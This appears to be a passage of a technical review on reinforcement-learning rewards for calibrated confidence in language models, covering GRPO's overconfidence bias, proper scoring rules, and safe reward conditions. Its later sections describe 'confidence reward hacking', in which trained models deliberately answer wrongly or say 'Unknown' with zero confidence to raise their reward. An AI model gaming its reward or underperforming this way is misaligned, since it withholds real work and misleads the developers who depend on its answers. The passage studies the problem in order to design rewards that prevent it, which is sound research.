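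Gan and colleagues compared direct training with reinforcement learning on SanSi, a typed decision model that runs its layers up to eight times before answering. They trained one version directly on the sum of the Brier and logarithmic scores throughout. The other switched to reinforcement learning after 200 of its 1,000 steps, drawing 32 answers at a time and rewarding each with "correct minus stated probability". On 10,027 test questions, the two versions were about equally accurate, at 72.0% for direct training and 71.7% for reinforcement learning.

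The model trained with reinforcement learning had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the directly trained model in all three pairs of runs, at 0.076 against 0.093 overall. But it gave a firm answer to 21.6% of the questions that lacked the necessary evidence, compared with 17.5% for the directly trained model. Fitting one parameter on labelled development data improved calibration much more than reinforcement learning did, cutting the directly trained model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.026.

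### How normalisation can undo a proper score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that it can turn a strictly proper score into a reward for overconfidence.

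Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a group contains two responses, one forecasting 0.7 and the other 0.8. The table shows the advantage of the response at 0.8 under a logarithmic reward. The response at 0.7 has an advantage of the same size with the opposite sign.

| Advantage of forecasting 0.8 | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average subtracted | 0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
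| Also divided by the standard deviation | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Without the division, the overconfident forecast of 0.8 loses about three times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, so on average training discourages it. With the division, only the order of the two rewards matters. The 0.8 forecast gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so training reinforces it.

Larger groups have the same problem when their forecasts lie close together. Over a small range, any smooth score is nearly a straight line, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the line's steepness. A forecast slightly above the group average then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when the event does not. Training therefore raises the forecasts whenever the event is more likely than not, however high they already are, and lowers them otherwise. This happens with any smooth, strictly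 proper score, including the Brier score.

Bereket and Leskovec attribute the effect to the difference between the two standard deviations. Once the forecasts cluster above 0.5, their logarithmic rewards vary more when the event does not happen, so GRPO divides the penalty for overconfidence by a larger number. The bias is small while the model's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It grows as they concentrate and grows further as they become overconfident, which creates a feedback loop.

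On a graded scale, the standard deviation likewise depends on which level is true. Dividing by it amounts to weighting cases by their true level, which shifts the best report, as explained in the section on the RPS.

In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained a very simple model to forecast yes-or-no outcomes in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. GRPO drove the forecasts to the lowest or highest value allowed, 0.01 or 0.99, depending only on whether the true rate was below or above one half. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether switching off one gene in a cell would strongly affect the activity of others:

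| Training method | ECE, simulated data | ECE, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Accuracy is almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the damage.

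Many methods also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which can interfere just as the division can. The penalty makes the model trade forecast quality against closeness to its old behaviour, so Turtel and colleagues left it out, along with the division.

### Five strictly proper rewards

Every strictly proper score has the same best report, so in theory unlimited training on any of them would lead to the same honest forecasts. Turtel and colleagues tested how far this holds for limited training. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. Each question came with summaries of articles published before a cutoff date. The researchers trained five versions for 200 steps with eight responses per question, and changed only the reward. They then sampled five forecasts for every test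 question:

| Reward | Brier | Logarithmic | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | **0.751** |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | **0.5132** | **0.0434** | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |

The Brier scores here count only the "yes" term. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Always forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204.

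Training mattered much more than which of the best rewards was used. The Brier and logarithmic rewards each improved the Brier score by about 0.02, with 95% intervals from roughly 0.01 to 0.03, and their improvements differed by 0.0005.

Turtel and colleagues scored every model with all five rules and found that training on a score did not reliably produce the best model on that score. The model trained on the Brier score came first on the Brier, spherical and Beta(8,8) scores, and the one trained on the logarithmic score came first on the logarithmic and Beta(2,8) scores. The model trained on Beta(8,8) came last among the five trained models on Beta(8,8).

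A likely reason is that Beta(8,8) gives the model little incentive to make precise forecasts on most of these questions. It gives a threshold of 0.1 less than a thousandth of the weight it gives 0.5, so when an event is unlikely, forecasts of 2% and 10% earn almost the same reward. The model's high ECE fits this explanation. But its responses were also about seven times as long as those of the spherical model (2,692 tokens against 363 on average), so the reward was not the only difference between the runs. Turtel and colleagues also used the same learning rate for all five rewards, which may have suited some better than others.

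### Bias, information and noise

Two models can reach nearly the same Brier score while making different errors. Turtel and colleagues looked for such differences with a method that their coauthor Ville Satopää and three colleagues published in 2021. It separates bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the variation that does not. Murphy's split of the Brier score has no separate term for noise.

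The method fits a statistical model to the forecasts and estimates how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model. The contributions are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative number means that the component got worse:

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
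| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

With every reward, more than half of the improvement came from reducing bias. Recalibrating the untrained model on labelled cases might have achieved much of that reduction without reinforcement learning. The logarithmic and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement, but the logarithmic reward made forecasts steadier and the Brier reward made them more informative.

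Combining several forecasts of the same event removes noise but adds little information, so it should help a noisy, well-informed model more than a steadier one. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of the five forecasts for each question, the Brier score improved from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the Brier-trained model and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the other. Someone who can get only one forecast per case has more reason to choose the steadier model.

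All these figures come from one training run per reward. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The table gives the averages, with the range in brackets:

| Measure | Logarithmic reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1651 (0.1638–0.1670) | 0.1662 (0.1635–0.1682) |
| Logarithmic | 0.5126 (0.5096–0.5184) | 0.5242 (0.5195–0.5268) |
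| ECE | 0.0426 (0.0312–0.0632) | 0.0655 (0.0589–0.0732) |
| AUC | 0.7395 (0.7354–0.7431) | 0.7395 (0.7331–0.7521) |

The Brier reward's small lead on the Brier score became a small deficit, and its lead on AUC disappeared. The logarithmic reward kept its lead on the logarithmic score in every run. It also kept the lower average ECE, though its worst run overlapped with the Brier runs.

The contrast in the kinds of error also held up. Relative to logarithmic training, Brier training contributed 2.46 points more through information, 2.28 points less through noise and 1.19 points less through bias. The extra noise offsets the extra information, which may be why the two rewards tie on AUC. For yes-or-no forecasts from this model, the logarithmic reward has a modest advantage in calibration, and the evidence gives no reason to choose the Brier reward to get a better Brier score.

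### Does distance help as a reward?

Yes-or-no questions cannot test whether a reward should account for the order of levels. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on an ordered scale to forecast the speed of kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Testing many versions of a kernel on a real processor is slow, so the model read the code and predicted how much faster or slower a new version would run than a reference. It gave a probability to each of eight ordered bins of speedup.

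The paper compared three rewards. The first, exact-match accuracy, was 1 if the most probable bin was the true one and 0 otherwise. The second added 1 minus half the Brier score to the first, and the third instead added 1 minus the RPS divided by 7, which the paper calls the CRPS. Both combined rewards are strictly proper, because exact-match accuracy is proper and adding a strictly proper score breaks the ties between the honest forecast and others with the same expected accuracy.

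Training lasted 20 iterations with eight responses per comparison. The test set contained 480 kernels from six tasks. These are the changes from the untrained model:

| Reward | Speedup recovered (points) | ECE | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correctness and CRPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correctness and Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Speedup recovered measures how useful the forecasts are for a search. An engineer ranks the kernels by expected speedup, runs only the top-ranked ones, and compares the best of those with the best available. The figure is an average over searches that run from 1% to 50% of the kernels. Khan and colleagues describe the result as unexpected, because they thought the CRPS would produce the better ranking by giving partial credit for near misses.

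The result on recovered speedup is too uncertain to decide between the scores. The untrained model recovered 82.9% of the available speedup, with a standard deviation of 3.85 points across three repeats. If the trained models vary as much, the difference between two averages of three repeats has a standard error of almost 4 points, which is larger than the 3.1-point gap between the Brier and CRPS rewards. The measure is noisy because it depends only on the fastest kernel selected, and at the smallest budget the selection contains at most about five kernels. The repeats resample answers from the same trained model, so they also leave out variation between training runs.

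The Brier reward improved ECE by much more than the spread of 0.011 between repeats. But under ECE a forecast is right only if its most probable bin is exactly the true one, so the CRPS-trained model gets no credit for being one bin away instead of five. Even after Brier training, ECE was about 0.335, so the stated confidence was still far from the observed accuracy.

Forecast error is the absolute gap between the true speedup and a typical speedup for the most probable bin, so it depends on distance only through that bin. All three rewards increased it, by 16 to 20%, with the smallest increase under the CRPS. This is unsurprising, because the correctness part of each reward favours the most probable bin, while the median gives the lowest absolute error. The study's three main measures do not include the trained models' Brier score or RPS, either of which would have measured the quality of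 the whole distribution.

The two added terms also differed in strength. Suppose a model thinks two neighbouring bins are equally likely. Reporting 0.5 for each instead of claiming certainty about one of them raises its expected reward by 0.25 with the Brier term. With the CRPS term, the gain is only 0.036, because the CRPS is divided by 7. The reward for correctness is 1 in both cases. The CRPS term may therefore have been too weak to matter, which would explain why its results are so close to those of correctness alone. However, the model's reasoning grew longer with the CRPS term and shorter without it, which suggests that the term had some effect. Repeating the experiment with the CRPS multiplied by 7 would separate the effect of distance from the effect of scale.

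The experiment gives clearer evidence against rewarding correctness alone. In the untrained model, higher confidence mostly went with smaller errors. Khan and colleagues measured violations of this pattern on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the error never rises with confidence. The untrained model scored 0.22. Training on correctness alone raised the score to 0.52, and adding the Brier term lowered it to 0.05. An engineer who runs only the kernels the model is unsure about relies on its confident predictions having smaller errors.

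Khan and colleagues then used the Brier-trained model in a real search, letting it choose which quarter of the proposed kernels to run. With the same number of runs on the processor, this search found a faster kernel than an ordinary search on three of the six tasks, tied on one, and fell 5% and 7% short on the other two. The ordinary search used no forecasting model, so the comparison doesn't show that the Brier reward was responsible for the gains.

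### Rewarding a set of ratings together

A model that writes a single rating can still have a forecast distribution, which repeated sampling reveals. Rewarding each sample separately tends to collapse this distribution. If the reward is minus the squared error, the best sample is always the mean, so training pushes all samples towards it. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) instead reward the samples as a set in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*.

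For $K$ sampled numbers $x_1, \dots, x_K$ and a true value $y$, the reward of the set is minus its CRPS, in the same distance form as the RPS:

$$R = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} |x_k - y| + \frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l} |x_k - x_l| .$$

To divide the credit among the samples, the method removes one sample at a time and measures how much the set's reward falls. In an example from the paper, the samples are 3, 4 and 8 and the true value is 5:

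| Sample | Reward from squared error | Reward of the other two | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | −1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.25 | 0.36 |

The full set has a reward of −0.89. The sample 8 is the worst by squared error, but as part of the set it earns as much credit as 4, the closest sample, because it is the only one above the true value. The 3 adds little beyond what the 4 provides.

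Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the running time and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to predict simulated data. They used 12 samples per question in training and averaged 32 samples for each prediction at test time. On the running time of GPU kernels, the rank correlation with the true values was 0.66 for the set reward, 0.60 for the squared-error reward and 0.61 for ordinary fine-tuning. The set reward also had the lowest error on all three molecular datasets.

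The larger gain was in the spread of the samples. A 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. After the same correction for spread, the average gap between actual and intended coverage was 0.03 for the set reward, 0.15 for fine-tuning and 0.42 for squared error. Spread alone did not explain the better predictions. On kernel running time, the squared-error reward gave a correlation of 0.59 with a bonus for variance and 0.52 with a bonus for randomness in the model's output. These results favour scoring the distribution over scoring each number. They don't show that using distance in the score helps, because the comparison did not include a reward that scores the whole set but ignores distance.

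The same method would work for a judge that rates severity from 1 to 5, but the formula slightly undervalues spread because it counts each sample's zero distance from itself. With 12 samples, the judge who believed (0.40, 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30) would get the best expected reward by sampling from about (0.39, 0.16, 0.05, 0.11, 0.28), which is close enough for most purposes. But training would drive the probability of level 5 to zero whenever its true chance was below 1 in 24. Replacing $2K^2$ with $2K(K-1)$ removes this bias, which is a good idea on a severity scale because the top level is rare.

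## Rewards for an answer and its confidence together

When a model answers a question and then states its confidence in the answer, a proper score gives it a reason to state its confidence honestly but no reason to try to answer correctly. The model can always give an answer it knows is wrong, report zero confidence in it, and be perfectly calibrated. A model that forecasts a kernel's speed doesn't have this option, because it cannot change how fast the kernel runs.

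Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call the resulting failure confidence reward hacking. A model deliberately answers wrongly because giving a wrong answer with low confidence earns a higher reward than trying to answer correctly.

### What an honest attempt is worth

Suppose a model that tries its best has a probability $p$ of answering correctly. It states a confidence $c$ and receives $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. Under a strictly proper score the best confidence is $c = p$, so the best expected reward for an honest attempt is

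$$V(p) = p\,f(p) + (1-p)\,g(p).$$

If the reward is minus the one-term Brier score, then $f(c) = -(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, which gives

$$V(p) = -p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = -p(1-p).$$

This is negative unless $p$ is 0 or 1. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.21 if it tries to answer, while one that writes nonsense and states zero confidence gets 0, the highest reward available.

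Adding 1 for a correct answer changes the best expected reward to $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, so an honest attempt always earns more than a deliberate error, which still gets 0.

The size of the Brier penalty matters, however. Doubling it gives $p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1)$, which is negative below $p = 0.5$, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. Multiplying the penalty by $k > 1$ makes giving up the better choice whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. The full two-outcome Brier penalty is twice the one-term version, so combining it with a reward of 1 for correctness produces the unsafe reward.

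With the logarithmic score, a right answer pays $1 + \ln c$ and a wrong one pays $\ln(1-c)$. The best expected reward is then $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative below about $p = 0.65$. The table compares honest attempts with a deliberate error, which gets 0 under all four rewards:

| Reward | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
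| Correctness plus Brier | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |

A model can learn to exploit this loophole through reinforcement learning without any planning. If one of several sampled responses says "unknown" with zero confidence, and the honest attempts earn an average reward below 0, that response has a positive advantage on average and becomes more probable.

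### Correctness plus Brier

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed the correctness-plus-Brier reward and proved that it favours both the answer most likely to be right and an honest confidence in it. They also showed that any bounded proper score has the same property when combined with a large enough reward for correctness. No finite reward is large enough for the logarithmic score, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

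They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To vary the difficulty, they removed neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence. The comparison models included one trained on correctness alone and a separate classifier trained to predict whether that model's answers were right. The tests used HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs in place and six datasets unlike the training data:

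| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness alone, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

The last row is the clearest case of confidence reward hacking. Damani and colleagues took the model already trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it the best possible calibration error. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, training could no longer make the answers worse, and accuracy stayed at 62.0% with an ECE of 0.08.

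The combined reward clearly fixed the overconfidence. Prompting alone did not, since asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34. The gain in telling right answers from wrong ones was smaller. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the combined reward had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with about 0.24 for stating 62% for every answer. After training on mathematics, the separate classifier matched the combined reward's ECE of 0.10 and had a slightly better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.17, but it requires running a second large model.

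Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they tested the same reward on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8%, compared with 56.9% after training on correctness alone, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 52.1%, compared with 59.5%. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes which behaviour earns the most reward, not how quickly limited training finds it.

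### The condition for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues worked out which pairs of functions $f$ and $g$ are safe in general. Three conditions are necessary and sufficient for a reward that never makes dishonesty or a deliberate error strictly better:

1. At every confidence $c$, $c f'(c) + (1-c) g'(c) = 0$, so a model whose confidence is accurate gains nothing from a small change in it.
2. The reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises.
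3. At the lowest confidence, a right answer pays at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two make the score proper. The third protects effort, and its origin is easy to see. The slope of $V$ is

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p) + \big[p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\big],$$

and the first condition makes the bracket zero. Trying harder therefore pays as long as being right pays more than being wrong at the same confidence. That gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a developer only has to check it there. Correctness plus Brier just passes, with 0 for both a right and a wrong answer at zero confidence. With twice the Brier penalty, a right answer stated with zero confidence gets −1, and with the logarithmic score it gets minus infinity.

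The third condition also shows how to fix the logarithmic score. Tan and colleagues had models state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and converted it so that the lowest possible value was 1/202. Multiplying the logarithmic term by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, ensures that a right answer earns a higher reward than a wrong one at every confidence above 1/203, which includes every value the model can state. Restricting the confidence values bounds the logarithmic term, as clipping does, and the scaling makes that bound small enough to meet the condition.

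### Giving up on the hard questions

To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. They left out the division by the standard deviation that causes overconfidence. In one version of HotpotQA they removed two of each question's ten paragraphs, so its difficulty depended on how many of the relevant ones remained:

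| Reward | Both relevant paragraphs left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic, scaled by 1/ln 202 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone or logarithmic alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

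The pattern fits the theory well. With twice the Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easiest questions and more than half on the hardest. With the unscaled logarithmic score, which has a higher threshold, it lost more at every level of difficulty. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

An unsafe reward does not always have this effect. On BigMath, the easier of the two mathematics sets, the model trained with a doubled Brier penalty got 31.9% of the hardest third right, compared with 32.3% for the model trained on correctness alone, even though giving up should have earned more reward on most of those problems. On DeepMath, the harder set, the same reward drove accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty. The correctness-trained model got about two thirds of BigMath right but fewer than half of the DeepMath problems. One possible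 explanation is that a model first learns whether trying earns more reward than giving up across the whole dataset, and only later distinguishes between questions. Tan and colleagues do not settle when hacking occurs.

Damani and colleagues also had mixed results with the logarithmic score. In a toy task, a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic reward, it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the Brier reward. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy with the logarithmic reward was 59.5%, and they saw no sign of hacking. But they tested only questions that included both relevant paragraphs, so they could not tell whether the model had given up on questions with paragraphs missing.

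ECE and the Brier score cannot reveal this behaviour, because both improve when a model gives up. Total accuracy can also miss it if gains on easy questions hide losses on hard ones. Developers should therefore track accuracy separately by difficulty and compare the results with those of a model trained on correctness alone.

### Safe rewards that lean one way

Many rewards meet all three conditions but differ in which confidence errors they penalize most. Correctness plus Brier penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Tan and colleagues built the Overconfidence-$k$ family, which penalizes overconfidence less, and a mirror-image family, Underconfidence-$k$. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores is at the cautious end, and it gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

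The table shows how much a model with a 70% chance of being right loses by claiming 50% or 90%. The next column gives the best expected reward on a question that the model has a 40% chance of getting right, and the last gives accuracy on the easiest third of DeepMath:

| Reward | Loss from claiming 50% | Loss from claiming 90% | Best reward at $p = 0.4$ | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
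| Correctness alone | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 53.1% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 53.2% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.16 | 51.1% |
| Brier–logarithmic hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 | 0.09 | 33.1% |

Training mostly shifted the models' confidence in the intended direction. On BigMath, the model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident, and the one trained with Overconfidence-1000 was slightly less so. Correctness plus Brier and the hybrid both produced good calibration. The same trend appeared on the other datasets and with two other small models, except in one case where many badly formatted answers distorted the accuracy.

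Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness alone. The hybrid is a large exception on DeepMath, where accuracy fell by 20 points on the easiest third and 13 on the hardest. This may be because the hybrid gives a model that is bad at a task little reward for improving. All four rewards rise by 1 in total as a model goes from certain failure to certain success, but the hybrid rises by only 0.09 over the first 40 percentage points. Correctness plus Brier has a milder form of the same weakness, which may account for some of the accuracy that Lee and Lee's models lost. Halving the Brier penalty would raise the reward at $p = 0.4$ from 0.16 to 0.28, but it would also halve the incentive to state an accurate confidence.

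### Thresholds for answering at all

Benchmarks that count only right answers create the opposite problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most popular benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as an error, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

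Their remedy is to give partial credit $t$ for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. Paying nothing for declining and deducting

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

for an error creates the same incentive. A threshold of 75% corresponds to a deduction of 3, and one of 90% to a deduction of 9. Kalai and colleagues would state these terms in the question itself, because the right threshold depends on the use. When they did so for four leading models of the time, the models declined more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. With deductions of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

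These thresholds lead back to the correctness-plus-Brier reward, because a reward can add up such quizzes over all thresholds, just as a proper score adds up decision losses. A model that states a confidence $c$ answers in the quizzes with thresholds $t$ below $c$ and declines in the rest. If each quiz has a weight $w(t)$, the total rewards are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt .$$

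With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, a right answer scores $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one $-c^2$, which is correctness plus Brier. Equal weights give the hybrid. Tan and colleagues, building on earlier work, prove that every reward meeting their three conditions has this form, apart from fixed rewards for right and wrong answers. An honest model's expected reward is $(p-t)/(1-t)$ for a quiz it enters and zero for one it declines, so a higher chance of being right can never lower its total expected reward.

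A model learns much less about calibration from a reward with a single confidence threshold than from one that scores confidence across the whole range. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half credit for declining to answer, so it only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. They then tested it with instructions to answer every question and state its confidence. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as that of a model trained on correctness plus the Brier score, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31.

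Some developers want a model to decline below a threshold and also state its confidence above it. Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting constants from a safe reward so that giving up earns more below a chosen threshold, but this doesn't always have the intended effect. Applied to correctness plus Brier with a threshold of 0.3, their method gives $V(p) = (p - 0.3)^2$. This starts to rise at 0.3, but a deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0.09, and an honest attempt earns more than that only above $p = 0.6$. A simpler way is to keep the original reward and give 0.09 for an explicit "I don't know". Since an honest attempt earns $p^2$ on average, answering earns more exactly when $p$ exceeds 0.3.

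### When answers earn partial credit

All these proofs assume that an answer is either right or wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) lets a model give several answers with a confidence for each, but still marks each one right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. Partial credit is natural on an ordered scale, but the obvious way to extend the correctness-plus-Brier reward to it fails.

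Suppose a judge rates incidents on a three-level scale and earns a credit $u$ of 1 for the true level, 0.5 for a miss by one level and 0 for a miss by two. It also states the credit $m$ that it expects, and its reward is $u - (u-m)^2$. For one incident, the judge believes that level 1 has a probability of 65% and level 3 a probability of 35%, and that level 2 is impossible:

| Rating | Expected credit | Reward $u - (u-m)^2$ | Reward $u^2 - (u-m)^2$ |
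|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |

The reward in the third column favours level 2, the only rating the judge knows is wrong. Level 2 is certain to earn half credit, so the judge can predict its credit perfectly and avoid any penalty. The expected penalty is the variance of the credit. With right-or-wrong marking, this variance is $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the chance $p$ of being right, but with partial credit the judge can reduce it by choosing a safer answer. A condition for ordered levels would have to exclude rewards that favour predictability at the expense of credit.

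Replacing $u$ with $u^2$ fixes this case. The reward becomes $2um - m^2$. If the expected credit is $\mu$, stating $m = \mu$ gives the highest expected reward, $\mu^2$, so an answer with higher expected credit always has a higher maximum expected reward. When $u$ can only be 0 or 1, $u^2$ equals $u$ and the reward is the familiar correctness plus Brier, so the two versions are identical under right-or-wrong marking.

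This version asks the model only for its expected credit. If a model must give a probability for each of three or more possible marks, no strictly proper reward can always rank its answers by expected credit. The highest expected reward under such a rule is a strictly convex function of those probabilities, so it cannot be constant over all answers with the same expected credit. Some answers therefore earn a higher expected reward than others that are equally good, and they still do when the others' expected credit is very slightly higher.

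A weaker guarantee is possible if credit rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 over $K$ marks, and the reward is this credit minus $1/(K-1)$ times the ranked probability score of the model's forecast of its own mark. The best expected reward is then the squared probability that the answer's mark lies above a boundary between marks, averaged over all the boundaries. This is the $p^2$ result applied at each boundary, so the model can't gain just by lowering its chance of reaching any mark. It may still prefer a safe half-credit answer, as the judge above would.

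For a rating task, a developer can avoid the conflict by asking the judge for a probability for each severity level instead of a rating and a confidence. The judge cannot change the true level, so a strictly proper score rewards both honesty and better information, and the application can then choose the rating with the highest expected credit. This method does not work when the model is graded on its own work, such as an essay or a program. For that case, nobody has yet proved an equivalent of the three conditions that covers every reward with partial credit, and the experiments described here do not show whether models would learn to prefer safe, mediocre answers.
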